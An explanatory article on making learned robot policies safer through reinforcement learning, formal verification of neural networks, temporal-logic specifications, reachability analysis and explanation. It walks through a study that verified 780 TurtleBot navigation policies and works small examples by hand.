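# Reinforcement learning, formal verification and explanation for safer robots and human-robot interaction

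## What do learning, proof and explanation each contribute to a safe robot?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Roboticists use it to teach robots to navigate, walk and grasp, usually by adjusting a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. The trained network can perform very well, but it has no written rules that someone could read to check whether the robot is safe.

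Formal verification addresses part of that problem. It uses computers to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model covers. Research on explanation addresses another part by looking for ways to tell people why a robot acted as it did, or when it is likely to go wrong. Learning gives the robot its skill, proof can rule out particular failures, and a good explanation lets a person check or correct the robot.

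### A robot that learns to reach a target

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained a small wheeled research robot, the TurtleBot 3, to reach a target without using a map or hitting anything. Seven lidar sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart, use laser beams to measure distances of up to one metre across the half-circle in front of the robot. Two further inputs give the direction and distance of the target. A neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units uses these nine numbers to choose whether to move forward, turn left or turn right.

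The usual mathematical setting for such learning is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *S* (where the robot, the obstacles and the target are);
- a set of actions *A*;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function *R*;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The next state depends only on the current state and action. The TurtleBot does not fit this scheme perfectly, because its seven beams do not reveal the whole arena, so two different places can produce the same readings.

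A policy, written π, is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Here the policy is the network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*. When γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, for instance, a crash 200 steps ahead weighs about 13% as much as a crash now.

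For the TurtleBot, Amir and colleagues set the reward at each step to

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target. The robot thus gains by getting closer and pays a little for every step. They added +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision.

This formula penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them, so the policy can offset the penalty with reward gained elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, a policy that hits an obstacle just short of the target in one run out of a hundred loses an average of 0.02 of reward per run, exactly what it would gain from routes twenty steps shorter. *ROVER* (2025) describes a TurtleBot with 24 lidar readings, five turning speeds and an extra penalty for coming close to obstacles. The extra penalty makes risky routes less rewarding but still doesn't rule them out.

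Researchers can also track unsafe events as a separate cost and cap its expected total. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this limits only the average, so individual runs can still exceed the cap. A policy can reliably complete its task and still be unsafe. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, tested a simulated navigation policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It reached its goal in all 10,000 runs but exceeded its safety budget in about 10.6% of them. A version of PPO that penalises unsafe events during training reduced that to 2.0%, but missed the goal in 5.8% of runs.

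### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the robot completes *n* test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, a clean record has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Experiments on physical robots often have about that many trials. The survey describes one method that was tested 30 times on each of four tasks, and even 30 successes on a task would leave a bound of 9.5%. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs.

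The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. GS and colleagues achieved this in a simulator by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run. Runs in which a robot drives up and down the same corridor all afternoon are not independent, and *Physical AI* warns that trials on real robots may be correlated. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. One policy that GS and colleagues examined failed in 2.9% of runs, well below their 5% limit, but it failed in 38.9% when they added moderate noise to its sensor readings.

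A proof covers every input in a stated range without sampling, including inputs that a tester would meet once in a million runs or never think of. Amir and colleagues started with 780 TurtleBot policies that had each succeeded in at least 96% of runs during training. For 752 of these, a verifier found sensor readings on which the robot would drive into an obstacle at the next step even though another direction was free. Only two policies passed all six checks, three for collisions and three for endless turning.

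The 752 policies may crash only rarely, because a policy can have a high success rate and still fail on some inputs. The search for bad inputs doesn't estimate how often they occur, so measuring that still requires tests. The team did reproduce unwanted behaviour on a physical robot, so the flaws were real.

A proof also holds only for the property and the model that someone wrote down. The TurtleBot collision checks concern a single decision, given a set of sensor readings. One metre from the robot, neighbouring sensor beams are about half a metre apart, so a table leg can stand between them without changing any reading. A proof about readings therefore cannot rule out the robot steering towards it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still end up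 somewhere unsafe, because errors compound over a long run. Proofs about whole runs need a model of how the world responds to the robot, and most methods assume that this model is known or nearly right. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses statistical testing instead, because formal methods usually put strict limits on the structure of both the policy and the environment model. It seems sensible to want both proofs and statistical tests for a robot that will work in a cluttered building.

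### Stating what must never happen

Before anyone can prove that a robot is safe, someone has to say exactly what "safe" means. Temporal logic is the standard language for this. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain, it extends ordinary logic, with its "and", "or" and "not", by operators about time: "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". The central requirement for the wheeled robot is short:

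$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\textit{collision}$$

**G** stands for "globally" and is read as "always", and ¬ is read as "not". The formula reads "always not collision", meaning that the robot does not hit anything at any step of the run.

This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Goodall and colleagues define it exactly as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Once the robot has hit a wall, the run has failed whatever happens later, and a simple monitor can detect the failure immediately.

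"Eventually target" (**F** *target*), by contrast, is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point. No finite stretch of driving can refute it, since the robot might still arrive. A specification needs both kinds of property, because a robot that never moves satisfies "always not collision". Without a map, Amir and colleagues could not express "eventually target" in full, so they checked only that the robot does not turn on the spot forever. They also measured caution and found that, of the two policies that passed every check, one needed twice as much clear space ahead as the other before it would move forward.

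Where chance plays a part, the requirement can take a probability:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\textit{collision}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

If ε is 0, the robot must be safe with probability 1, and if ε is 0.01, it may collide in at most one run in a hundred. This limit is stricter than a cap on average cost because it restricts the share of runs in which anything goes wrong.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

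A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a range of inputs, and a condition on the outputs. The user normally uses the inputs and condition to describe behaviour that should not occur. To check for a collision straight ahead, Amir and colleagues restricted the front reading to values that mean an obstacle is close enough to hit, and the other readings to values that leave room to turn. They also required that the robot had not yet reached its target. The verifier then searched for any inputs within those limits that make the network choose "forward".

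If it finds one, it returns that combination as a counterexample: nine concrete numbers that an engineer can feed to the network or recreate in the arena. If it establishes that no such combination exists, the result is a proof that the property holds over the whole range. (Tools report these results as SAT and UNSAT, for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", so that SAT is the bad news.)

The verifier may also stop without an answer, and a developer who counts that as a pass has no guarantee. Amir and colleagues ran 4,680 queries with a limit of 12 hours each. Queries about a single decision usually took seconds, while those about twelve decisions in a row usually took a few hours. The 9.6% of queries that timed out were all about twelve decisions in a row. Imprecision can also leave the question unanswered. Many verifiers save time by computing outer limits on what the network could produce,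 and Marzari and colleagues note that these limits can be too loose to give an answer.

Some faster programs only search for violations, for example by following the network's gradients towards a bad output. In the TurtleBot study, one such program found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. If such a program finds none, the policy may be safe, or the program may have searched in the wrong places.

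### Three meanings of "explanation"

One kind of explanation tells a bystander why a robot took a particular action. If the TurtleBot turns left, a useful explanation identifies the sensor readings behind the decision, perhaps the short distances on the front and right-hand beams. Some methods can also prove that the robot will always turn left given those readings, whatever the other sensor readings are.

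An engineer who is about to release the robot wants to know *when it fails*. The answer describes a region of situations. Marzari and colleagues define it as the set of all inputs *x* in a chosen range $\mathcal{X}$ for which the network *f* gives an output in the unsafe set $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}\}.$$

A counterexample is one point in this set. Knowing the set's extent helps an engineer choose where to collect more training data or where a backup should take over. Even a tally of verifier results can expose a pattern. Among policies trained with the Reinforce algorithm, Amir and colleagues found 125 cases of endless circling, 120 of them to the right. An engineer can act on that pattern without knowing why the networks mostly circle that way.

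When a separate component, called a shield, blocks the policy's chosen action and substitutes another, one can ask why the original action was forbidden. The answer depends on the safety rule and the shield's model of the world. For example, the action may have been forbidden because moving forward would have brought the robot into contact with the box. This explanation can be correct even if nobody understands the policy's network.

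A true answer to one of these questions can mislead someone who is asking another. For 699 of the 780 TurtleBot policies, the verifier found readings with an obstacle straight ahead for which the network drives the robot forward. But a bystander who learns that a short front reading caused the left turn may well conclude that the robot always turns away from obstacles in front of it.

### From hand-written controllers to learned policies

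Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Model checking developed around it. A model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that a property holds or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. Roboticists later applied these tools to controllers that contained no learning, so an engineer could write out their rules.

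In the 2010s the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project, a collaboration between groups at Hertfordshire, Liverpool, Bristol and the University of the West of England, studied robots that help people at home and at work. In *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues argued that no single technique was enough to assess the safety of such a robot. Formal verification can examine all of the robot's possible choices, but it relies on a "vastly simplified environmental model". Simulation is more realistic, but it samples only some cases and leaves out real human behaviour. Studies with users show how people behave around the robot and what they think of it.

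The project planned to prove the design correct against a specification, test the implementation in simulation, and let users judge the result against what they had asked for. The plan had not yet produced findings, but the project's diagnosis of what each technique lacks still fits the numbers above.

Neural networks then took over more of the robot's decisions, so verification had to cover trained functions as well as hand-written programs. Manganaris and colleagues observe that a 2019 survey of formal methods for autonomous robots left deep learning largely unexamined. In 2022, Amir and colleagues presented their TurtleBot study as the first to show that network verification can identify flawed learned policies on real robots. They left moving obstacles to later work.

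## How can a trained robot policy be checked by proof?

The simplest thing to prove about a policy concerns a single decision: for every sensor reading in a stated range, the network does not pick a particular bad action. In the query for such a proof, a precondition *P* limits the inputs, the network *N* turns each input into a score for every action, and a postcondition *Q* describes outputs that should never occur. The verifier then looks for an input *x* that satisfies

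$$P(x) \land Q(N(x)).$$

*Q* is the negation of the requirement, so if no such *x* exists, the requirement holds throughout the range.

For the TurtleBot, Amir and colleagues wrote the check for a collision straight ahead like this:

- the front beam reads between 13.5 and 18.5 cm (the sensor sits in the middle of the robot, whose own body takes up the first 13.5 cm);
- the other six beams read at least 20 cm, which leaves room to turn;
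- the target may lie in any direction, provided the robot has not already reached it;
- "forward" scores higher than "left" and higher than "right".

The last line is *Q* and the rest is *P*. A forward step covers 5 cm, so a robot that drives on from such a position hits the obstacle within two steps. The query contains no map of the room and no record of the robot's earlier actions, so, as Marzari and colleagues point out, general-purpose network verifiers can answer it without a model of the environment.

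### A policy small enough to check by hand

Take an invented policy with three inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: the distance to the nearest object in front (*F*), the distance to the nearest object on the left (*L*) and the distance to the goal (*G*). It has two actions and takes the one with the higher score:

$$\text{forward} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F - 0.2) + 0.1\,G, \qquad \text{left} = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - 0.1).$$

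A ReLU, or "rectified linear unit", leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The TurtleBot networks also consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, but they have 32 ReLUs instead of two.

Suppose the robot must turn left whenever *F* is at most 0.3 and *L* is at least 0.5. The highest possible forward score is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, at *F* = 0.3 and *G* = 1. The lowest possible left score is 0.4, at *L* = 0.5. The left score is therefore always higher, so these two calculations prove that the robot turns left for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

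Now let *L* be as low as 0.15. At *F* = 0.3, *L* = 0.15 and *G* = 1, forward scores 0.3 and left scores 0.05, so the robot drives on, which is a counterexample. One cause is that a distant goal adds to the forward score however close the obstacle is. Even at *F* = 0, the goal alone gives forward a score of 0.1, which is still higher than the left score of 0.05.

### Solving the query case by case

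Constraint solving treats the network as a system of equations. The weighted sums are linear, and computers routinely solve large systems of linear constraints. Each ReLU is nonlinear but has only two linear pieces. It outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Once the solver has chosen a piece for every ReLU, the whole query is linear.

In the toy policy with *L* at least 0.5, *L* − 0.1 is always positive, so only the ReLU on *F* needs two cases. If *F* is at most 0.2, forward equals 0.1*G* and cannot exceed 0.1. If *F* is between 0.2 and 0.3, forward equals 2*F* − 0.4 + 0.1*G* and cannot exceed 0.3. Left always scores at least 0.4, so neither case has a solution. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the property holds.

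Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver of this kind, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. Marabou, the verifier in the TurtleBot study, began as a re-implementation of Reluplex, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how its search has changed since. Marabou first replaces each undecided ReLU with a looser constraint. It then adjusts a candidate solution to reduce its total violation of the true ReLU constraints. If the total reaches zero, the candidate is a real counterexample. Otherwise Marabou splits the ReLU with the most influence on the total into its two cases and searches each in turn. It also recalculates the range of every unit during the search, which often settles which case of a ReLU applies and makes a split unnecessary.

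Without such savings, *n* undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. One TurtleBot decision has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Twelve decisions in a row involve 384 ReLUs and up to 2³⁸⁴ cases, a number with 116 digits.

Clever pruning usually removes almost all of these cases, but nobody knows a method that does so for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set that illustrates this difficulty by turning 3-SAT, a classic hard puzzle, into questions about ReLU networks. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

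The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0. The clause above fails only when *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1, and ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such unit per clause, the network can count failed clauses. Network inputs can also be fractions such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Two more units per variable can detect these, because ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input produces no failed clauses and no fractions. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

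### Bounding all the outputs at once

Bound propagation starts from the other end. Instead of hunting for one bad input, the verifier pushes the whole input range through the network and computes outer limits on the scores. The result is an over-approximation: it contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it can't. If this larger set misses all the unsafe outputs, so does the real one, and the property is proved. If it overlaps them, the verifier has learned nothing yet, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that never occur. (If the whole set lay inside the unsafe region, every input in the range would be a violation.)

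The hand calculation above was a small bound propagation, and its limits were exact because each input affected only one score. Limits get loose once inputs are connected. Suppose *F* is still at most 0.3 and the left side is clearer than the front by at least 0.25, so *L* ≥ *F* + 0.25. If the scores are bounded separately, the forward score can reach 0.3, while *L* can be as low as 0.25 and the left score as low as 0.15. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. But the two extremes can't occur together, because the forward score reaches 0.3 only when *F* = 0.3, and *L* is then at least 0.55.

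Splitting the range fixes this. For *F* up to 0.2, forward is at most 0.1 and left is at least 0.15. For *F* between 0.2 and 0.3, forward is at most 0.3, *L* is at least 0.45 and left is at least 0.35. Left is higher than forward in both parts, which completes the proof. Verifiers do this on a large scale using a method called "branch and bound". They split the input range or a ReLU, bound each part, set aside the parts they have proved and split the rest again. Each split can double the number of parts, so the worst case is still exponential.

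A verifier can often avoid splits by bounding each score with a linear formula instead of a pair of numbers. For *F* between 0 and 0.3, ReLU(*F* − 0.2) never rises above the straight line *F*/3 that joins its endpoints. With *G* at most 1, this gives

$$\text{forward} - \text{left} \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{2}{3}F + 0.1\right) - \left(F + 0.15\right) \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{3}F - 0.05 \;<\; 0.$$

Left wins everywhere without a single split, because the formula keeps track of the fact that both scores depend on *F*.

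The verifier α,β-CROWN applies this idea to every layer of a network, using graphics processors for speed. Many different lines are valid bounds on a ReLU, and the "α" refers to tuning their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The "β" refers to including the information from each split in the bounds. The tool came first among the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025, and *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that it has won every year since 2021.

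The two approaches have borrowed from each other. Marabou computes CROWN-style bounds at each stage of its search, and α,β-CROWN uses an exact solver for some smaller networks. The choice still affects running time. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and found that bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. They recommend constraint solvers to engineers who want concrete counterexamples for debugging. Many of the tools perform about equally well on ACAS Xu, a much older set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query, though some had originally taken days or never finished.

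### What proofs found in 780 TurtleBot policies

Amir and colleagues used verification to choose between policies that they could not distinguish by testing. They trained policies with three algorithms: DDQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly; and PPO, which combines the two ideas. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and saved five policies per seed after different amounts of training, for a total of 260. They limited the hidden layers to 16 units, down from 64 in an earlier design, partly because small networks are quicker to verify.

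The three collision checks place the obstacle straight ahead or 30 degrees to either side. The three loop checks cover alternating right and left turns, circling left, and circling right. A loop involves several decisions, and what the robot senses at each one depends on its previous turn. This dependence is hard to specify without a map.

The team avoided this problem by making the robot turn 30 degrees at a time, the same as the angle between neighbouring beams. After a right turn, each obstacle appears at the same distance, one beam further left. If the readings were $l_1, \ldots, l_7$, they become $l_2, \ldots, l_8$, and only $l_8$ is new. This "sliding window" lets a query link two copies of the network to check for an alternating loop, or twelve to check for a full circle. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that returns to the same readings will repeat the same turns forever.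 The method works because the robot stays in place, and proofs about a moving robot also need a model of how it moves.

| Training algorithm | Policies with a collision violation (of 260) | Policies that can alternate right and left forever (of 260) | Circling queries that found a loop | Circling queries with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 112 of 250 answered | 270 of 520 |
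| Reinforce | 256 | 145 | 125 of 407 answered | 113 of 520 |
| PPO | 236 | 214 | 56 of 452 answered | 68 of 520 |

The two policies that passed all six checks were both trained with PPO; the other 778 each violated at least one property. However, PPO's policies were more likely than Reinforce's to get stuck alternating. More than half of the circling queries for DDQN gave no answer (last column), nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit, so DDQN's true number of loops could be much higher.

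Extra training could also undo a good property. The team compared the five policies from each seed and found that a guarantee against circling held at one stage but failed at a later one 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof applies to one fixed set of network weights, so an engineer who trains the policy further has to run the verifier again.

The team measured each policy's caution with a "bravery" score, the inverse of the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which the policy would ever move forward. They found this distance to the nearest centimetre by binary search, using the verifier to check each candidate distance. One of the two remaining policies may advance when the obstacle is slightly more than 42 cm away. The other never advances when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm, although the sensors reach only one metre, so it would have trouble reaching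 any target near a wall.

The team searched only for violations in which the bad action won by a clear margin. For each algorithm, they set this margin at the 75th percentile of the observed gaps between the best and second-best scores. In the toy policy with *L* at least 0.25, forward can beat left by up to 0.15. A query that required a margin of 0.2 would be unsatisfiable, yet the robot could still drive into the obstacle. The proofs for the two surviving policies therefore rule out only violations that meet the margin, and the count of 752 policies with a collision violation may be too low.

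Gradient search found about two-thirds as many collision violations as the verifier. Using the same margins, it found 88% as many for Reinforce but only 53% as many for DDQN. It made only one attempt per query, taking 40 small steps from the centre of the input range, and more restarts would probably have narrowed the gap on the TurtleBot. For comparison, Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers of one set of image networks in the 2025 competition used a similar attack with 1,000 restarts to screen out easy cases.

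### How often would the robot meet a bad reading?

A violation does not show how often the robot would meet the bad reading, because the query allows every combination of readings within its limits. Some combinations would occur in ordinary rooms. For example, a flat wall 18 cm ahead gives about 21 cm on the neighbouring beams, which fits the conditions for a forward collision. Others would occur only in a very unusual room, such as one with a ring of posts that makes the beams alternate between 20 cm and a metre. The verifier may return either kind, and each counts as one violation.

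Amir and colleagues justify the wide range by noting that a robot without a map could meet any arrangement of obstacles. That seems right for a robot that will go into unknown buildings, but less so for one that will only work in a single warehouse. They take their ranking of the algorithms to show that PPO's policies are more robust to corner cases, but not necessarily that they perform better.

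Finding that a policy can break a rule does not show how often it will. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in a follow-up on the same kind of robot, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*. They wrote three rules for sensible driving and penalised policies during training for breaking them. One rule forbids turning back and forth on the spot. In simulation, ordinary policies broke it about 13 times per run, while policies trained with the rules almost never did. Marabou still found a violation in 22 of the 60 rule-trained policies it checked, and in all 60 ordinary ones.

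Unlike the simulations, the proofs still showed which 38 of the rule-trained policies satisfied that rule on every input the query covered. For a rule against turning more than 180 degrees, Marabou found violations in 51 of the ordinary policies and in none of the rule-trained ones. It proved 41 of the rule-trained policies compliant but ran out of time on the other 19, even with a 36-hour limit per query.

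The tests on a physical TurtleBot partly address the concern about frequency by showing that the flaws are not just numerical artifacts. But Amir and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or how often a flawed policy failed.

That gap may not matter much for choosing a policy. If two policies succeed equally often and only one has a known way of hitting a wall, a developer can pick the other without losing performance. The choice is harder when nearly every candidate fails verification. Two passing policies out of 780 is a workable result for someone who can train hundreds of small networks cheaply, but a developer with three expensive policies may find that all of them have violations, and would then need to know which violations are likely.

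### What newer verifiers add

Some recent tools give more than a yes or no answer. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method that combines linear bounds with probabilistic reasoning to calculate an upper limit on the chance that a policy picks an unsafe action within a given region of inputs. It doesn't require a specific model of the sensor noise. Related methods measure how much of the input range is unsafe. Both kinds of result are closer to what a developer wants to know, but finding out how often the robot enters the region being checked still takes data from the place where it will work.

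Verification has also become faster. Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN by Zhou and colleagues, removes parts of the search that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the rest. The α,β-CROWN team says it reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on one set of queries about the stability of neural network controllers.

Developers have also started to test the verifiers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a claim that none exists, reported as "unsatisfiable", is much harder to check and could be false because of a bug in the verifier. The 2025 competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. One of its test sets, SoundnessBench, consists entirely of queries with counterexamples that are hard to find by gradient search, so a verifier that reports "unsatisfiable" on any of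 them probably has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues also list a tool, SobolBox, whose "unsatisfiable" results are based on sampling and are described as high-confidence but unsound, so developers need to know which kind of tool produced a result.

When Marabou finds no counterexample, it can produce a proof for a separate program to check. The proof is a tree of all the cases Marabou considered, with a short piece of algebra for each one showing that the constraints contradict each other. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, this works with only some of Marabou's features and not yet with its parallel mode, so a developer may have to choose between a faster answer and one that a second program has checked.

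## How can safety be proved over a whole run?

A robot can obey a proven rule at every decision and still crash. For example, a cart might drive towards a wall at 1 m/s and be able to slow down by at most 1 m/s per second. A verifier has proved that its policy always brakes once the wall is within 30 cm. But the cart needs 50 cm to stop, so if it starts braking only at 30 cm, it hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. It had to start braking at least 50 cm from the wall, where the rule did not yet apply.

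Small errors can also add up, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. In a corridor, a robot with 20 cm of space on its left can safely drift 1 cm left in one step, but it will touch the wall after 20 such steps.

A proof about a whole run therefore needs a model of the world as well as the policy, unless the robot only turns on the spot, as in the TurtleBot loop checks. If *x* is the robot's state (its position and speed, say) and *f* is the model that gives the next state, the two form a closed loop:

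$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

### Following every possible state forward

Reachability analysis starts with all the states in which a run could begin and computes where the robot could be after one step, two steps and so on. If $X_t$ is the reachable set at step *t*, the next one is

$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) \mid x \in X_t \,\}.$$

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers. Computing the exact sets is infeasible for nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes, so tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. The bounding software behind α,β-CROWN can do this. It treats the policy and the model as one long calculation, bounds the result, and uses those bounds as the input range for the next step, as *Bridging Control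 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains.

These larger sets can grow quickly. Suppose a robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m from a wall and slows down as it approaches, so that each step covers half the remaining distance *d*:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \tfrac{1}{2}d_t.$$

A simple tool bounds the distance and the movement separately, then subtracts the movement from the distance. In the first step, the distance starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m and the movement is between 0.5 and 0.6 m, so the tool computes a new distance of at least 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 m and at most 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 m.

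| Step | True distance from the wall (m) | Distance computed from separate bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.15 | −0.2 to 0.475 |

The true set halves in size at every step, but the computed set keeps growing and reaches the wall at step 3. The predicted collision is a false alarm because the shortest distance and the longest movement never occur together, just as the toy policy's extreme scores never do.

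*Closing the Loop* (2026) calls this simple method "concrete" reachability. The alternative, "symbolic" reachability, expresses each later state in terms of the starting state. In this example, $d_3 = d_0/8$, which gives the exact set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a version that encodes several steps as a single optimisation problem. This gives tighter sets, but each problem is larger.

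A similar loss occurs when a state has several dimensions. If a tool encloses a slanted or curved set in a box, the corners of the box contain states that the robot cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward. Manganaris and colleagues describe how this "wrapping effect" spoiled many early analyses, and how later tools reduced it by replacing the network with a polynomial that stays close to it over the relevant range. A real robot also keeps moving between decisions, so *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the network's command and then follows the motion continuously until the next command.

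The analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps, but it can sometimes prove safety for every step. Suppose the robot starts within 1.2 m of the wall without touching it. After one step, it is within 0.6 m and still not touching the wall. This new range lies inside the starting range, so no later step can bring the robot into contact with the wall.

Engineers can also work backwards from a collision to find every state that could lead to one. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by treating the problem as a game between the robot and the worst possible disturbance. The standard method stores the answer on a grid of states, so a six-dimensional system with 100 grid points per dimension needs a trillion points. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the answer, which scales better, but the approximation has not been proved correct.

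Forward methods need an accurate model, usually one without randomness. Manganaris and colleagues found that researchers had mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. If the real robot moves differently from the model, it can leave the computed sets, and the proof no longer applies.

### Bounding the probability of failure

Many trained policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For these policies, it is useful to know how likely the robot is to fail within *k* steps. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assess this probability with an abstraction that groups infinitely many states into a finite number of regions.

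For each region of states, the method computes the lowest and highest probability with which the policy picks each action, and a region containing every state that action could lead to. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If a range is too wide, the method splits the region and repeats the computation.

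A model checker then assumes the worst throughout: the worst part of each region and the worst probability in each range. Suppose that everywhere in some region the policy makes a fatal move with a probability between 5% and 10%, and otherwise stays in the region. Over two steps, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, though the true figure could be as low as 9.75%. Bacci and Parker prove that this calculation never gives too low an answer. For any state *s* in a region ŝ,

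$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\mathbf{F}^{\le k}\,\textit{fail}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_{\hat{s}}^{\max\max}(\mathbf{F}^{\le k}\,\textit{fail}),$$

where $\mathbf{F}^{\le k}$ means "within *k* steps" and "max max" refers to the two worst-case assumptions.

They tested the method on policies for three simulated tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, avoiding a collision with the car ahead, and balancing a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

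| Task | Steps covered | Lowest bound on failure | Time for that bound | Highest bound, with other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0% | 33 minutes | 63% |
| Following a car | 7 | 3.1% | 152 minutes | 62% |
| Pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 69 minutes | 5.7% |

Such a bound should not be read as an estimate. For the ball, rectangular regions gave a bound of 63%, but all of that came from the abstraction, because eight-sided regions proved that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps.

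The horizons are also short, typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. In the driving task, the car can start 3 m behind the one ahead while moving 4 m/s faster. It can brake at only 1 m/s², so it would need 8 m to match speeds, and no policy could prevent a collision from that start. The 3.1% bound is still correct, because that collision usually comes after the seventh step.

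The method needs a formula for the effect of every action, and it assumes that all the randomness comes from the policy. In the driving task, the car ahead always travels at 28 m/s, so the 3.1% figure no longer applies if a real driver in front brakes.

### Splitting states only where the proof needs it

Policy predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions, called predicates, they satisfy, such as "*x* + *y* is at most 1". It starts with very few predicates and adds more only when a proof attempt fails.

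Suppose a robot starts in cell 9 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 9 and a wall at cell 0. At each step, its policy either moves it one cell towards the wall or stops it. The policy stops the robot at cell 3, but if the robot were placed in cell 1, it would drive into the wall. The first abstraction groups cells only by whether the robot has hit the wall, so it has two groups: cell 0 and cells 1 to 9. Because of the mistake at cell 1, the abstraction has a path from the group of cells 1 to 9 into cell 0, which looks like a crash.

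A solver then tries to reproduce this crash from cell 9 and fails, because the robot never gets past cell 3. The counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only in the abstraction. The algorithm therefore adds the question "is the cell number 2 or less?", which separates cells 1 and 2 from the rest. No move now leads out of cells 3 to 9, which proves the policy safe. A check of single decisions would have reported cell 1 as a violation, although the robot never goes there.

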